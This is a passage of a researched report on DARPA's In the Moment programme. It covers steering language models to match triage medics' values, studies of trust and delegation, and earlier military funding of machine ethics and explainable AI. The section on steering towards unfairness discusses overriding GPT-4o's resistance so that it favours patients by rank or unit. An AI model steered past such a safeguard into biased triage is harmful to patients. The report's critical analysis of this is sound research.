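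The same software did much worse when it was scored against real people's answers. *ALIGN* also tested whether the models could answer opinion surveys as people of a particular region, education or income would. Adding a description of the group raised Mistral's average accuracy from 47.6% to 54.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 58.6% to 58.8%. For people earning $100,000 or more, Llama's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.4%.

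Income and region don't predict people's opinions well, so this isn't a fair test of the triage attributes. But it suggests that matching a researcher's label is much easier than predicting a person's opinions.

### Scoring the options before choosing

Kitware also tried a method in which the language model rates the options but does not choose between them. *Steerable Pluralism* calls this few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute in the target, the model receives a definition of the attribute, five similar questions with worked ratings, and all the possible answers at once. It then writes its reasons and gives each answer a score between zero and one. A fixed formula chooses the answer whose scores are closest to the target.

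The distance between an answer's scores *s* and the target *t* is √Σ(*s* − *t*)², summed over the attributes. Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for obedience to authority. Answer A scores 0.8 for care and 0.7 for authority, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.1. The distances are 0.73 and 0.41, so the system chooses B. If the target for authority changes to 1, the distances become 0.36 and 0.98, and the system chooses A.

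This design is sensible because a user can inspect the ratings and change the target without running the language model again. It also reduced the models' tendency to favour answers with high values, because the formula has no built-in bias.

The method was only modestly accurate when Kitware tested it on two civilian datasets. One has 336 morally loaded questions from Reddit, with chatbot answers that paid workers had labelled. The other has 500 prompts, each with two replies that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Across all possible targets, average accuracy was between 55.1% and 56.2%, compared with about 50% for random choice. On a smaller sample of targets, with several ratings averaged for each answer, a small Llama model reached 58.1% on the Reddit questions and 59.0% on the rated replies. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B reached 68.4% on the rated replies.

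These tests were harder than the triage ones because they used targets between the extremes and combined up to six attributes. They were also closer to the task of representing a real person. *Steerable Pluralism* found that steering by prompt worked less well as the target included more attributes, and on the rated replies it did no better than chance when the target included all five.

By January 2026, Kitware was extending this approach to cybersecurity for the programme's second phase. Its algorithms now predict how relevant each attribute is to a decision, so that they can weigh attributes against each other. In a formula like the one above, relevance could weight each squared difference. The decision to disconnect an infected server would then depend on how much the defender cares about confidentiality and availability, and on how much disconnecting it would affect each.

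Kitware also describes software agents that pursue human-defined priorities in simulations. Some of these agents learn by trial and error. This is a bigger step than the change of subject because an agent makes a series of decisions that alter its own situation, whereas the earlier systems picked from a fixed list. Kitware calls the approach transferable but gives no accuracy figures for the cybersecurity work, so there is still little evidence that it transfers.

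### Choosing from past cases

Parallax Advanced Research, the other contractor building decision-makers, started from an older kind of AI. Its Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate bases difficult decisions partly on the past decisions of trusted people, according to Drexel University, which worked with Parallax.

The system stores past situations together with the choices people made, an analysis of the likely results, and the attribute values those choices expressed. For a new question, it finds similar cases for each option, averages their attribute values, and chooses the option whose average is nearest the target. For example, if similar cases average a risk tolerance of 0.8 for a cheap insurance plan and 0.4 for an expensive one, the system chooses the expensive plan when the target is 0.5.

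Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues compared this approach with the weighted vote in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025). They rebuilt the voting method with GPT-4 and GPT-5, then tested all three systems on 1,000 questions about health insurance. Each system answered for three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1.

The older method and GPT-4 both scored 0.892, and GPT-5 scored 0.895, a lead of about nine answers out of 3,000. The language models' results are impressive because they had only a written description of each person, while the older method had 5,000 training examples. The voting method therefore also worked in a second subject, with much newer models.

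The language models did worst with the person whose risk tolerance was moderate, and the older method did better there. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe in words without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. That would be a problem for a programme meant to match individual surgeons, since few of them will be at 0 or 1.

The correct answers for moderate risk tolerance are also the least reliable. In the original data, choices were labelled high or low on two attributes, risk tolerance and a liking for many alternatives. The researchers turned the four combinations into a single scale of risk tolerance from 0.01 to 1, and trained a neural network to fill in values for the other options. A moderate score may therefore partly reflect how much someone likes having many alternatives. Training on data that used this scale may have helped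 the older system.

### The pull towards "high" answers

Heng Ji's group at the University of Illinois, which was part of Kitware's team, reported "frequent alignment errors" in the original 62 triage scenarios (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *DecisionFlow*). If the group is right, the earlier scores partly measured agreement with mistakes. The group revised the scenarios, had GPT-4o write variants and selected 200 by hand. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it answered some questions it had written.

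When Kitware won its contract in 2023, it described a system that would weigh medical knowledge, a decision-maker's attributes and the morality of each choice. DecisionFlow fits that description more closely than the prompts in Kitware's own software do. In DecisionFlow, a language model lists the relevant facts about each option, rates how much each matters to the target, drops the minor ones and calculates a total.

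In one example, a paramedic at a bombing can save either a young woman with severe injuries or the probable bomber, who is lightly injured but has stopped breathing. The system is meant to make a highly utilitarian choice. It scores each patient on medical urgency and chance of survival. The woman scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.625 and the bomber scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62, so the system treats the bomber. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the language model supplied every number in it. Three people who reviewed 80 cases found that scoring and filtering the facts was the least accurate step.

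The most interesting result concerns what GPT-4o did without this help.

| Method with GPT-4o | Accuracy on high targets | Accuracy on low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Target in the prompt | 88.0% | 22.0% |
| Target and step-by-step reasoning | 87.0% | 47.0% |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o had a strong bias towards the high options and mostly kept choosing them when prompted to choose low ones. Weaker models had less of this bias. Without a target, Qwen2.5 7B chose the high option 61% of the time and the 14B version 82%. More capable models may therefore be harder to steer towards low values, though three models from two companies are too few to establish this.

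DecisionFlow's improvement is less certain than it appears in the table because it depends on a threshold. The method discards facts rated below a set level of importance, which was 0.3 for the reported result. Accuracy on low targets drops to 30.5% with a threshold of 0.1 and to 37.5% with 0.5. Chen and colleagues seem to have chosen the best of five thresholds using the scenarios used to report the result, so the method might do much worse on new ones. They also compared it with ordinary majority voting but not with the negative votes that had worked well in 2024.

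DecisionFlow and the health insurance study are the clearest examples of reuse of the 2024 work, but neither is independent, because DARPA's programme paid for both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same contract that Kitware does. The scenarios and code are public, so independent researchers could repeat the tests, which would be especially useful for the disputed labels.

### Steering towards unfairness

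The same method can make a model ignore a patient's rank or favour patients because of it. The researchers wanted both to be possible because people's values differ and a model trained on average preferences can't reflect them all, as Hu and colleagues and *Steerable Pluralism* argue. Chen and colleagues consider GPT-4o's preference for high options a bias, and think a good system should match high and low targets equally well.

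Testing both ends also helps show whether the target has an effect. A model that treats everyone equally when the prompt asks for fairness might have done so anyway, so the test needs to check whether its choice changes when the target does.

A low level of an attribute isn't always worse. A medic who is low on moral desert treats the thief and the bystander according to medical need, as many doctors think they should. A medic who is low on protocol focus will break a rule when following it would do harm. A model that could be steered only towards the high end could not be steered towards either behaviour.

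Fairness is harder to defend this way. Some medics probably do favour their own side, and a programme that studies how people decide has reason to measure that. According to Dstl, the later trials with British medics included "affiliation focus", meaning whether a medic would prioritise someone from a similar military background. But building software that reproduces this bias is different from measuring it, because the software could apply the bias wherever the army installed it, not just to one surgeon's patients.

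The resistance that Chen and colleagues wanted to remove could also be useful. Many people would call it a safeguard if a model refused to favour high-ranking patients when told to. The combined figures from Chen and colleagues don't show how much of GPT-4o's resistance concerned favouritism and how much concerned harmless differences in style, such as following protocol. Safety researchers would need that breakdown before deciding whether the resistance was worth keeping.

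Hu and colleagues' method follows whichever target the user sets. It doesn't limit what a system can do, as a guardrail would, although they present their work as a step towards AI with "better guardrails". *ALIGN* likewise acknowledges that users can reduce biases or make them worse by swapping models.

Cohn and colleagues come closest to proposing a limit. They warn that software matched to a medic who cares strongly about quality of life could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They say personal values should supplement medical doctrine, not override it. The system could first rule out any choice that doctrine forbids, then use the medic's values to choose among the rest. None of these steering experiments tested such a limit.

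## Whether people trust and delegate to AI that shares their values

DARPA's plan assumes that medics will hand over more decisions to software that weighs them as they would. If they won't, steering a language model towards a medic's values is of little use to the programme. The programme's researchers have tested this assumption on military medics, emergency staff and untrained civilians. People usually trusted a decision-maker more when it shared their priorities, but the effect on their trust ratings was small.

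### The study of military medics

The evaluation team, McVay and colleagues, tested people similar to the intended users. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64. Fifty-two of the 75 were combat medics, and most of the others were emergency medical technicians, nurses or physician assistants. The breakdown lists no doctors, although one of DARPA's two examples of eventual use was software matched to a senior surgeon.

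Participants first answered probes on four attributes:

- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients close to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is the priority that someone gives to their own safety when there is danger.
- "Search or stay" is the choice between looking for more casualties and continuing to treat the current ones.

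The team then picked the alignment target closest to each participant's own answers and the one furthest away. Participants saw decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and a baseline with no target, and rated how much they trusted each.

The aligned system came significantly closer than the baseline to matching the four-attribute profiles of real participants, and it did so across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. This is a more relevant test than most of the earlier steering experiments, which used labels that researchers had written.

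Trust correlated with alignment at .22 when the systems varied on a single attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and at .23 when they varied on several (256 ratings from 64 people). When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

The evaluation team also tested whether the probes predict what people do without a list of options. In a virtual-reality scene, participants could move freely and treat casualties as they chose. McVay and colleagues report that the attributes predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, casualty tags, how participants positioned themselves and how they reacted to a threat. This is encouraging, because an attribute that appeared only in multiple-choice questions would be useless in the field. But they don't report the sizes of these effects, and an attribute can have a real effect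 on behaviour and still predict it poorly.

### How 5% and 85% fit together

Alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, which is the square of the .22 correlation. The rest comes from other things, including differences between people. *Passing the Buck to AI*, for example, cites earlier findings that reliance on AI varies with demographics and personality. The 5% may be an overestimate, because the team deliberately showed each person the best and worst matches, and a wider spread of alignment tends to raise the correlation.

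Alignment and trust can be weakly correlated even when a large majority pick the aligned system in a forced choice. Suppose four medics rate the baseline at 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and each gives the aligned system half a point more. The correlation is only .22 because the medics differ so much in how generously they rate, but all four would choose the aligned system.

The forced choice is a sensitive test because it removes differences between people, but it doesn't measure how strong each preference is. A medic who can barely tell the two systems apart counts as much as one who would refuse to work with the baseline.

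McVay and colleagues also found that the better the aligned system matched people, the more strongly they preferred it. Each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75, so someone who had been equally likely to pick either system would now pick the aligned one about 73% of the time. This odds ratio is different from the ratio of aligned choices to baseline choices, which is nearly six to one for an 85% majority.

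The 85% figure is less precise than it looks because each person made several choices. Cautiously treating the data as 64 separate choices gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The preference is real, but the true figure could be somewhat below 80%.

The result meets DARPA's targets of 60% for Phase 1 and 85% for Phase 2. DARPA's suggested design also included decisions by an experienced human as a control, but McVay and colleagues report only the three kinds of AI decision-maker. Their results therefore don't show whether medics would prefer the aligned system to a colleague.

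The trust target is harder to compare because DARPA asked for an intraclass correlation of 0.3 in Phase 1 and 0.5 in Phase 2, whereas McVay and colleagues report *r*. *r* is 1 whenever trust rises in step with alignment, but many forms of intraclass correlation also require the numbers themselves to agree. If three systems have alignment scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and trust ratings, on the same scale, of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, *r* is 1 but the intraclass correlation is about 0.3 by one common formula.

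On the same data, the intraclass correlation would therefore normally be no higher than *r*. If so, the study met the harder target for delegation but missed even the easier one for trust. The alignment score seems to predict well which of two versions people will prefer, but it seems poor at predicting how much a particular medic will trust a particular system. A commander deciding whether to field a single system would need to predict that trust.

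### Results from the measurement teams

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published online in October 2025 in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, reports two further studies. In the first, which used a mass-casualty scenario and six attributes, people trusted decision-makers more when the decision-makers' attributes were closer to their own. The second used more realistic medical details and two kinds of AI decision-maker, and alignment again predicted trust, as well as willingness to use the AI.

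Repeating the result with more attributes and different software makes it less likely that the effect depends on one attribute or one language model. But this is not an independent replication, because the research grew out of work by the programme's own contractors, including a four-page conference paper by Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025), *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. Two of that paper's authors, Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, were also among the primary researchers on the study of military medics.

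Soar Technology's results were less consistent. In the second of its three studies, Cohn and colleagues tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. Participants rated anonymous decision-makers without knowing whether these were people or machines. Alignment on the priority given to saving as many lives as possible did not significantly predict trust, and neither did alignment on the priority given to patients' later quality of life.

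This is weak evidence against DARPA's hypothesis because the study had only 32 participants. With one rating per person, a study of that size would detect a true correlation of .22 less than a quarter of the time. Participants gave several ratings each, which helps, but probably not enough to make the study reliable.

Before the third study, Soar shortened the scenarios, added a standard injury-severity score for each casualty, and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. Alignment now predicted both trust and delegation for saving lives, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent. Alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes only after Soar rescored the answers with a method it had developed in response to the weak result.

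Soar changed several things at once, so the study can't show which mattered. The severity scores may have made it easier to see which option would save more lives, and so to notice whether the decision-maker agreed.

### A pilot with civilians

Soar and the University of Massachusetts Lowell also tested people with no medical training. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 263 civilians, 218 recruited through Reddit and 45 through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

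Each participant made a choice in a written triage scenario, then saw what a synthetic decision-maker had chosen in a similar one. If the first scenario involved a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, the second did too, but the child and injury were different, which made it harder to notice that the choice was essentially the same. The decision-maker had made either the same choice as the participant or the opposite one, and the participant rated the decision-maker on a five-point scale.

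Alignment multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (*p* = .02). If half the participants would give at least a certain rating to a decision-maker that disagreed with them, about 65% would give it to one that agreed. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.3, so the true effect could be small or large.

The correlations were .22 in the MTurk group and .15 in the Reddit group, similar to the medics'. Their *p*-values appear to have been calculated as if every rating came from a different person, even though each person gave several. The regression behind the odds ratio is better evidence because it accounts for these repeated ratings.

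Smith and colleagues also varied access to explanations. One group could open an explanation with a button, another saw it automatically, and a third had none. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 (*p* = .10). A difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if explanations had no effect, but they count it as support for their hypothesis that explanations increase trust.

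They also conclude that explanations had the most effect when participants already agreed with the decision-maker, but combining their estimates gives the opposite pattern. The table shows the odds of a higher rating, relative to people who disagreed with the decision-maker and could see the explanation only by clicking a button.

| Explanation | Decision-maker disagreed | Decision-maker agreed |
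|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Shown automatically | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Explanations made little difference to people who agreed with the decision-maker, while people who disagreed seemed to trust it less when it gave no explanation. But the difference in the effect of explanations between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the pilot can't establish when explanations help. It provides stronger evidence on alignment, which here meant only that the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant.

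### Whether people want to delegate at all

In a forced choice, participants can't refuse both systems. An independent experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) let people refuse both, and many did.

Park and colleagues used a standard questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision but gave reasons based on a competing value. The third gave reasons based on the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision.

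Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40% of choices), followed by the adviser that matched both (31%) and the one that matched only the decision (29%). One explanation is that people who ask for advice want to hear an alternative they might accept. Delegation is a different task because they have to accept whatever the system decides.

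Park and colleagues then asked which adviser, if any, participants would use for new tasks such as making an apology, screening job candidates or moderating content. Preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons. But participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the job was only to give advice, 27% when it was to draft a message for review, and 38% when it was to act on their behalf.

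People who let an adviser act chose each of the three about a third of the time. The 85% preference among military medics was much stronger, but differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The medics compared decisions they had just seen, whereas Park's participants had to guess how the advisers would handle new tasks. Park and colleagues also inferred what people would favour from a general questionnaire, while McVay and colleagues used answers to triage questions. The 85% may therefore depend on people seeing a system's decisions on closely related questions before they delegate. A medic could do this in training, but not for every situation in the field.

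People with the strongest preferences between competing values were less willing to use any adviser for some tasks. For drafting, they refused 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest preferences. Strength of preference had no clear relationship with refusal when the adviser would act for them, perhaps because refusals were common in every group.

### Trust and trustworthiness

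Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. DARPA (2024) recognised the difference when it said it wanted AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The experiments measure whether people are willing to trust a system, but not whether the system is trustworthy.

Cohn and colleagues use the alignment score as their measure of trustworthiness, which blurs the distinction between the two. By that measure, software matched to a reckless medic is trustworthy for that medic, even if it harms patients.

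The studies also asked only the people making triage decisions, not the patients, whether they trusted the software. A wounded soldier would have good reason to distrust software that favoured members of another unit, even if it matched his medic's priorities.

The practical case for delegation also depends on how good the software's decisions are. Dstl, which ran the trials with British medics, suggests that greater confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups more quickly and so save lives. That is plausible if the software triages well, but greater confidence in software that triages badly would expose more patients to its mistakes. Dstl's account of the trials, published in March 2026, included no results on trust or patient outcomes.

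*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats delegation as a trade-off between shared values, accuracy and the actions available to the agent. Suppose one system shares all of a medic's values but misjudges the injuries in 30% of cases, while another departs from the medic's values in 10% of cases but misjudges the injuries in only 5%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the second system gets both the values and the medical judgement right in about 86% of cases, compared with 70% for the first. The medic should therefore prefer the second system, even though it is less aligned.

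In the Moment's main comparison uses the same software with and without an alignment target, so it doesn't test how people weigh shared values against competence. A medic choosing between real products would have to consider how competent each one is too, and might give that much more weight than shared values.

### The reply that there is no right answer

Critics object that In the Moment's researchers didn't measure patient outcomes. The researchers can reasonably reply that they can't fairly grade a system on whether it produces good outcomes if experts don't agree on what a good outcome is.

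Military practice partly supports them. *Enhancing Mass Casualty Response in the US Department of Defense* examined seven doctrine documents and found no standard approach to triage protocols, ethical questions or the care of casualties expected to die. Across 18 training courses for medics and corpsmen, teaching on mass-casualty response ranged from 3 to 18 hours. Linköping University's *Mass casualty triage as decision support in complex and resource constrained settings* also reports limited evidence and no universally adopted framework. An evaluator who marked every departure from one protocol as an error would be treating a local convention as the only correct answer.

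But researchers can measure outcomes without agreeing on how to weigh them. They could report separately how many patients survive, how long the worst injured wait for treatment and how well patients function later, and let medics argue about how much each matters. Disagreement about values would be a weak defence of a system that did worse on all three.

Soar's scenarios already included TRISS, an injury-severity score that trauma researchers use to estimate a patient's chance of survival. Kitware used a physiology simulator called Pulse to generate patients with different bodies, injuries and vital signs. With such tools, a team could roughly estimate how many simulated patients would survive under the aligned, baseline and misaligned systems, which trust ratings can't show.

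DARPA based its delegation targets on studies of triage nurses. Some of these studies examined how accurately nurses sort patients, which assumes that some triage decisions are correct. Ordinary emergency triage is easier than the dilemmas in the programme, but a system in the field would face both.

Some values also define what counts as success. If a medic wants to save as many people as possible, software matched to that medic fails by the medic's own standard when it chooses an option that saves fewer people.

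The reply therefore works for individual dilemmas but not for a whole system. Evaluators could mix the dilemmas with clear mistakes, such as ignoring a treatable bleed when nobody else needs help, and measure how far trust falls. If medics forgave the aligned system more than the baseline for the same mistake, alignment would be making errors harder to notice. McVay, Cohn, Smith and their colleagues don't report such a test.

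### Over-reliance on a system that agrees

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice, or leaving a decision to it, when a more careful person would have stepped in. It may be a particular risk with aligned systems, because people often treat agreement as evidence that a system is reliable.

The qualitative study *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found that clinicians looked for agreement with their own judgement, along with evidence of validation and consistent performance, before relying on the model. One clinician saw no reason to distrust it because "Everything fits with my own clinical judgment from what I've seen."

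This is a sensible check when the clinician is right, but it can't catch a mistake that the clinician and the software share. Suppose a clinician chooses between two options and gets one case in five wrong. Software with the same error rate but unrelated errors would disagree with the clinician in 80% of those wrong cases, giving the clinician a reason to look again, while software that copied the clinician's mistakes would disagree in none of them.

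In the Moment aims to copy a medic's priorities but not his mistakes, and the two can be hard to separate. A medic may pass over a badly injured patient because he cares about later quality of life, or because he underestimates her chance of recovery. His answer to the probe is the same either way, so software that learns from it could repeat the misjudgement as if it were a value.

People may also check an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, an effect Park and colleagues cite from earlier research. Their own experiment measured which advisers people preferred, not whether people missed errors, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be in triage.

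Hospitals also show signs of over-reliance, though the evidence here is second-hand. MedCity News' *Healthcare and AI Are in Need of Relationship Counseling* (2026) refers to peer-reviewed studies showing that radiologists may defer to AI triage labels more than intended, which can contribute to delayed care. The radiologists still make the final decision. With a human off the loop, nobody checks individual decisions, so people have to judge correctly beforehand when to trust the system.

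A single session is a poor test of that judgement. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, found that decision quality depends less on adding AI than on how people work with it, including whether their trust continues to match its performance over time. Smith and colleagues recommend following people as they use an aligned system repeatedly, including after it makes mistakes.

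## Earlier military funding of machine ethics, and how patrons shape research

The US military paid for research on machine ethics long before In the Moment and ASIMOV. In 2006 the Army began funding software to keep armed robots within the laws of war, and in 2012 the Navy asked whether people would trust a machine more if its moral judgements varied the way people's do. These projects are old enough to offer some evidence on whether defence money changes what researchers study.

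### An artificial conscience for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting. He told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that he was surprised not to be ridiculed. The Army Research Office then gave him $300,000 over three years. This was far less than any of his earlier defence grants, and Arkin thought the amount might reflect the Defense Department's level of enthusiasm.

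Arkin (2009) reported the results to the Army in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. He had surveyed opinion on lethal robots and built an artificial "conscience" for one. Its main part, the ethical governor, sits between the software that proposes an action and the controls that carry it out. The governor allows the robot to use lethal force only if a person has given it an obligation to engage that target and neither the laws of war nor the rules of engagement prohibit the attack. A drone with orders to destroy a vehicle would therefore hold its fire if the vehicle stopped inside a protected site.

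A second component showed the operator why the robot was refusing. Two people had to approve an override, and the system would message military lawyers for later review. Arkin's team also gave a simulated robot a model of guilt that changed its behaviour.

In the Moment copies a chosen person's values, whereas the governor enforces limits set by law. Soar's later suggestion that medical doctrine should take priority over a medic's personal values would combine the two approaches. But a governor is limited by the robot's perception, because it can't apply a rule about hospitals to a hospital the robot hasn't recognised. Arkin's team tested the software only in simulation.

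The survey produced some results that a military sponsor might not have wanted. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. 69% thought robots would make it easier to start wars, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order. The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so these figures don't represent the public. Arkin still published the results, and the Army cleared the report for unlimited release.

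The project led to a book, a journal article, six refereed conference papers and 26 talks. Evidence of military use is much harder to find. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers finish a project, hand it in and "get little or no feedback". His laboratory later presented the governor as a way to manage robots' behaviour more generally, when the lab was also looking at care for the elderly.

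Naval researchers still pursue a related idea. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* aims to check human-approved mission orders for ambiguity and contradiction, so that commanders can be confident a robot won't do what they have forbidden.

### The Navy's question about trust

The Office of Naval Research sponsored *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), which examined the risks, ethics and design of military robots. Four years later, the office offered much more money for research on moral reasoning itself, under the heading "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition".

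The Office of Naval Research asked for software that could make and explain commonsense moral judgements when rules such as the laws of war didn't settle what to do. The request appears in its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, with white papers due in October 2012. The office suggested demonstrating the software in scenarios involving wounded teammates, such as evacuating casualties from the front line.

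It also described "an area of intense interest", namely whether people would have more trust in systems that reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgement and gave commonsense explanations than in systems that followed strict utilitarian calculations or rules. This is close to the hypothesis behind In the Moment, which DARPA announced a decade later, though DARPA went further by trying to match a particular person.

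A team led from Tufts University won the grant. It was worth $7.5 million over five years, 25 times as much as Arkin's, according to *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014). Paul Bello, the programme's director at the naval office, told Tucker that even an unarmed robot might have to decide whom to evacuate or treat first, and that the Navy couldn't rule out robots in combat zones.

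Bello listed decision support among the applications in his slides, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*. He called existing efforts to formalise the laws of war and rules of engagement "point solutions" without general moral competence, a description that would cover Arkin's governor. He also presented the research as a direct response to the Pentagon's new directive on autonomy in weapons, but the Pentagon issued that directive in November 2012, after the deadline for white papers. Bello may have seen a draft, or he may have had the scientific idea first and found the policy reason afterwards.

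Tufts University lists about 50 publications from the project. One of them, which won a best-paper award in 2015, reported that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. That poses a difficulty for In the Moment, whose experiments mostly hid whether a person or a machine had made a decision. If medics expect a machine to follow different norms from their own, they may not want a decision-maker to copy them once they know it is a machine.

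Another paper, "Value alignment or misalignment – what will keep systems accountable?", appeared in 2017, so the Navy's money was reaching the civilian debate about alignment well before DARPA's current programmes. Other publications deal with robot touch and the dignity of older people in care. None of this work has an obvious naval purpose, and the project's lasting influence seems to have been on academic research rather than naval equipment.

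The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected at the time that such a robot would follow its designer's idea of ethics and "won't really care". He thought help for wounded soldiers was a good example, but told Tucker he would be deeply troubled if the military extended the system to lethal weapons. DARPA has since funded ethics research for triage and for weapons in separate programmes.

### Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy

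In 2016, DARPA proposed a different way to earn trust, through explanation. It issued its solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August, and Gunning (2016) briefed bidders the next day in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Some teams would build machine-learning systems that could explain themselves, and others would work on a psychological model of explanation. The test problems involved data analysis and autonomous systems.

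In a 2017 programme update, David Gunning, the manager of DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme, set out the questions a user should be able to answer, including why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, and when to trust it (Gunning, 2017). The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

The programme had a large effect on civilian research, or at least on its vocabulary. Researchers had used the abbreviation XAI since 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites an earlier survey that dates its popularity to DARPA's account of the programme. Search interest in "Explainable AI" has risen sharply since 2016, according to *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021). DARPA was only one influence, since deep learning was spreading at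 the same time, lawyers and computer scientists were debating a "right of explanation", and the Chinese government promoted explainable AI in its own 2017 plan.

DARPA didn't fully control the direction of its explainable-AI programme. It had proposed three strategies: getting deep-learning systems to produce explanations, building models that people can interpret from the start, and inferring an explainable model from an opaque one. Yet *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) judged that the programme largely focused on explaining deep-learning systems' individual decisions after the fact. Researchers were already excited about deep learning, and their enthusiasm may have shaped the results as much as DARPA's solicitation did.

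Research on explainable AI continued after DARPA's programme ended. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still cites DARPA's retrospective, but argues that a change of paradigm is overdue. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still following the programme in May 2022, when its notice *XAI* named Matt Turek as project lead, two months after he had announced In the Moment. Charles River Analytics also worked on explainable AI for DARPA before joining Kitware's ASIMOV team, so some of the people and firms carried over to the later programmes, along with the interest in trust.

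Assured Autonomy, which Scherlis listed alongside Explainable AI in a DARPA presentation, addressed safety more directly. DARPA wanted evidence, both from mathematical analysis before use and from monitoring during operation, that a vehicle controlled partly by machine learning would behave safely. One product was NNV, an open-source tool from Vanderbilt University that calculates the range of outputs a neural network can give for a range of inputs. An engineer can use such a tool to prove, for example, that a steering command will stay within safe limits under certain conditions.

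Research on verifying neural networks has continued in universities and industry, where engineers need the same guarantees for civilian aircraft and cars. Assured Autonomy is therefore a weak example of military funding redirecting research.

By 2018 the Pentagon planned to spend $2 billion on adding more AI to its weapons and other systems. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) cited an earlier warning from the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board that commanders had "significant concerns" about autonomy. Commanders won't use a system they don't trust, so the military had its own practical reason to fund research on trust.

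### Did Cold War money change physics?

Historians have argued about military patronage for decades, mostly in relation to physics. Paul Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) makes the classic case that military funding redirected research. It covers American physics from 1940 to 1960, when the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for most academic research in the field.

Forman concentrated on the field that produced the maser, the laser and better atomic clocks. The armed services wanted shorter wavelengths for radar and communications and more accurate timekeeping for navigation, so they supported physicists whose interests led in those directions. Charles Townes, who invented the maser, worked in a military-funded laboratory at Columbia University. He thought of the device in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy-sponsored committee on very short radio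 waves.

Nobody ordered Townes to invent the maser, and he could publish what he found. Forman argued that a patron can still redirect research when scientists have this kind of freedom. Physicists could choose projects that interested them, but the patron decided which interests got money, equipment and students. Over 20 years, he argued, American physics turned towards techniques and devices useful to the military, while physicists kept an illusion of autonomy.

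Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990). He argued that Forman, in saying the military had diverted physics, assumed that physics had a true path. Kevles thought there was no such path, because physics is whatever physicists do in the circumstances of their time. He also described physicists as partners in the national security system who helped shape it, and pointed out that it also paid for research with little connection to weapons, including high-energy physics.

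Kevles is right that no one can identify the physics that would have happened naturally, because every patron has purposes. Physics paid for by telephone companies would have had its own slant. But Forman's argument requires only that physicists would have done noticeably different work under a different patron, and historians can gather evidence on that by comparing countries, fields or periods with different funding.

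Forman was also writing about a patron that dominated its field. DARPA is far from dominant in AI alignment, where companies and charities spend heavily. If defence money redirects alignment research, it probably does so within a specialised area, such as matching a model to one person's values.

### What the Pentagon asks AI researchers for

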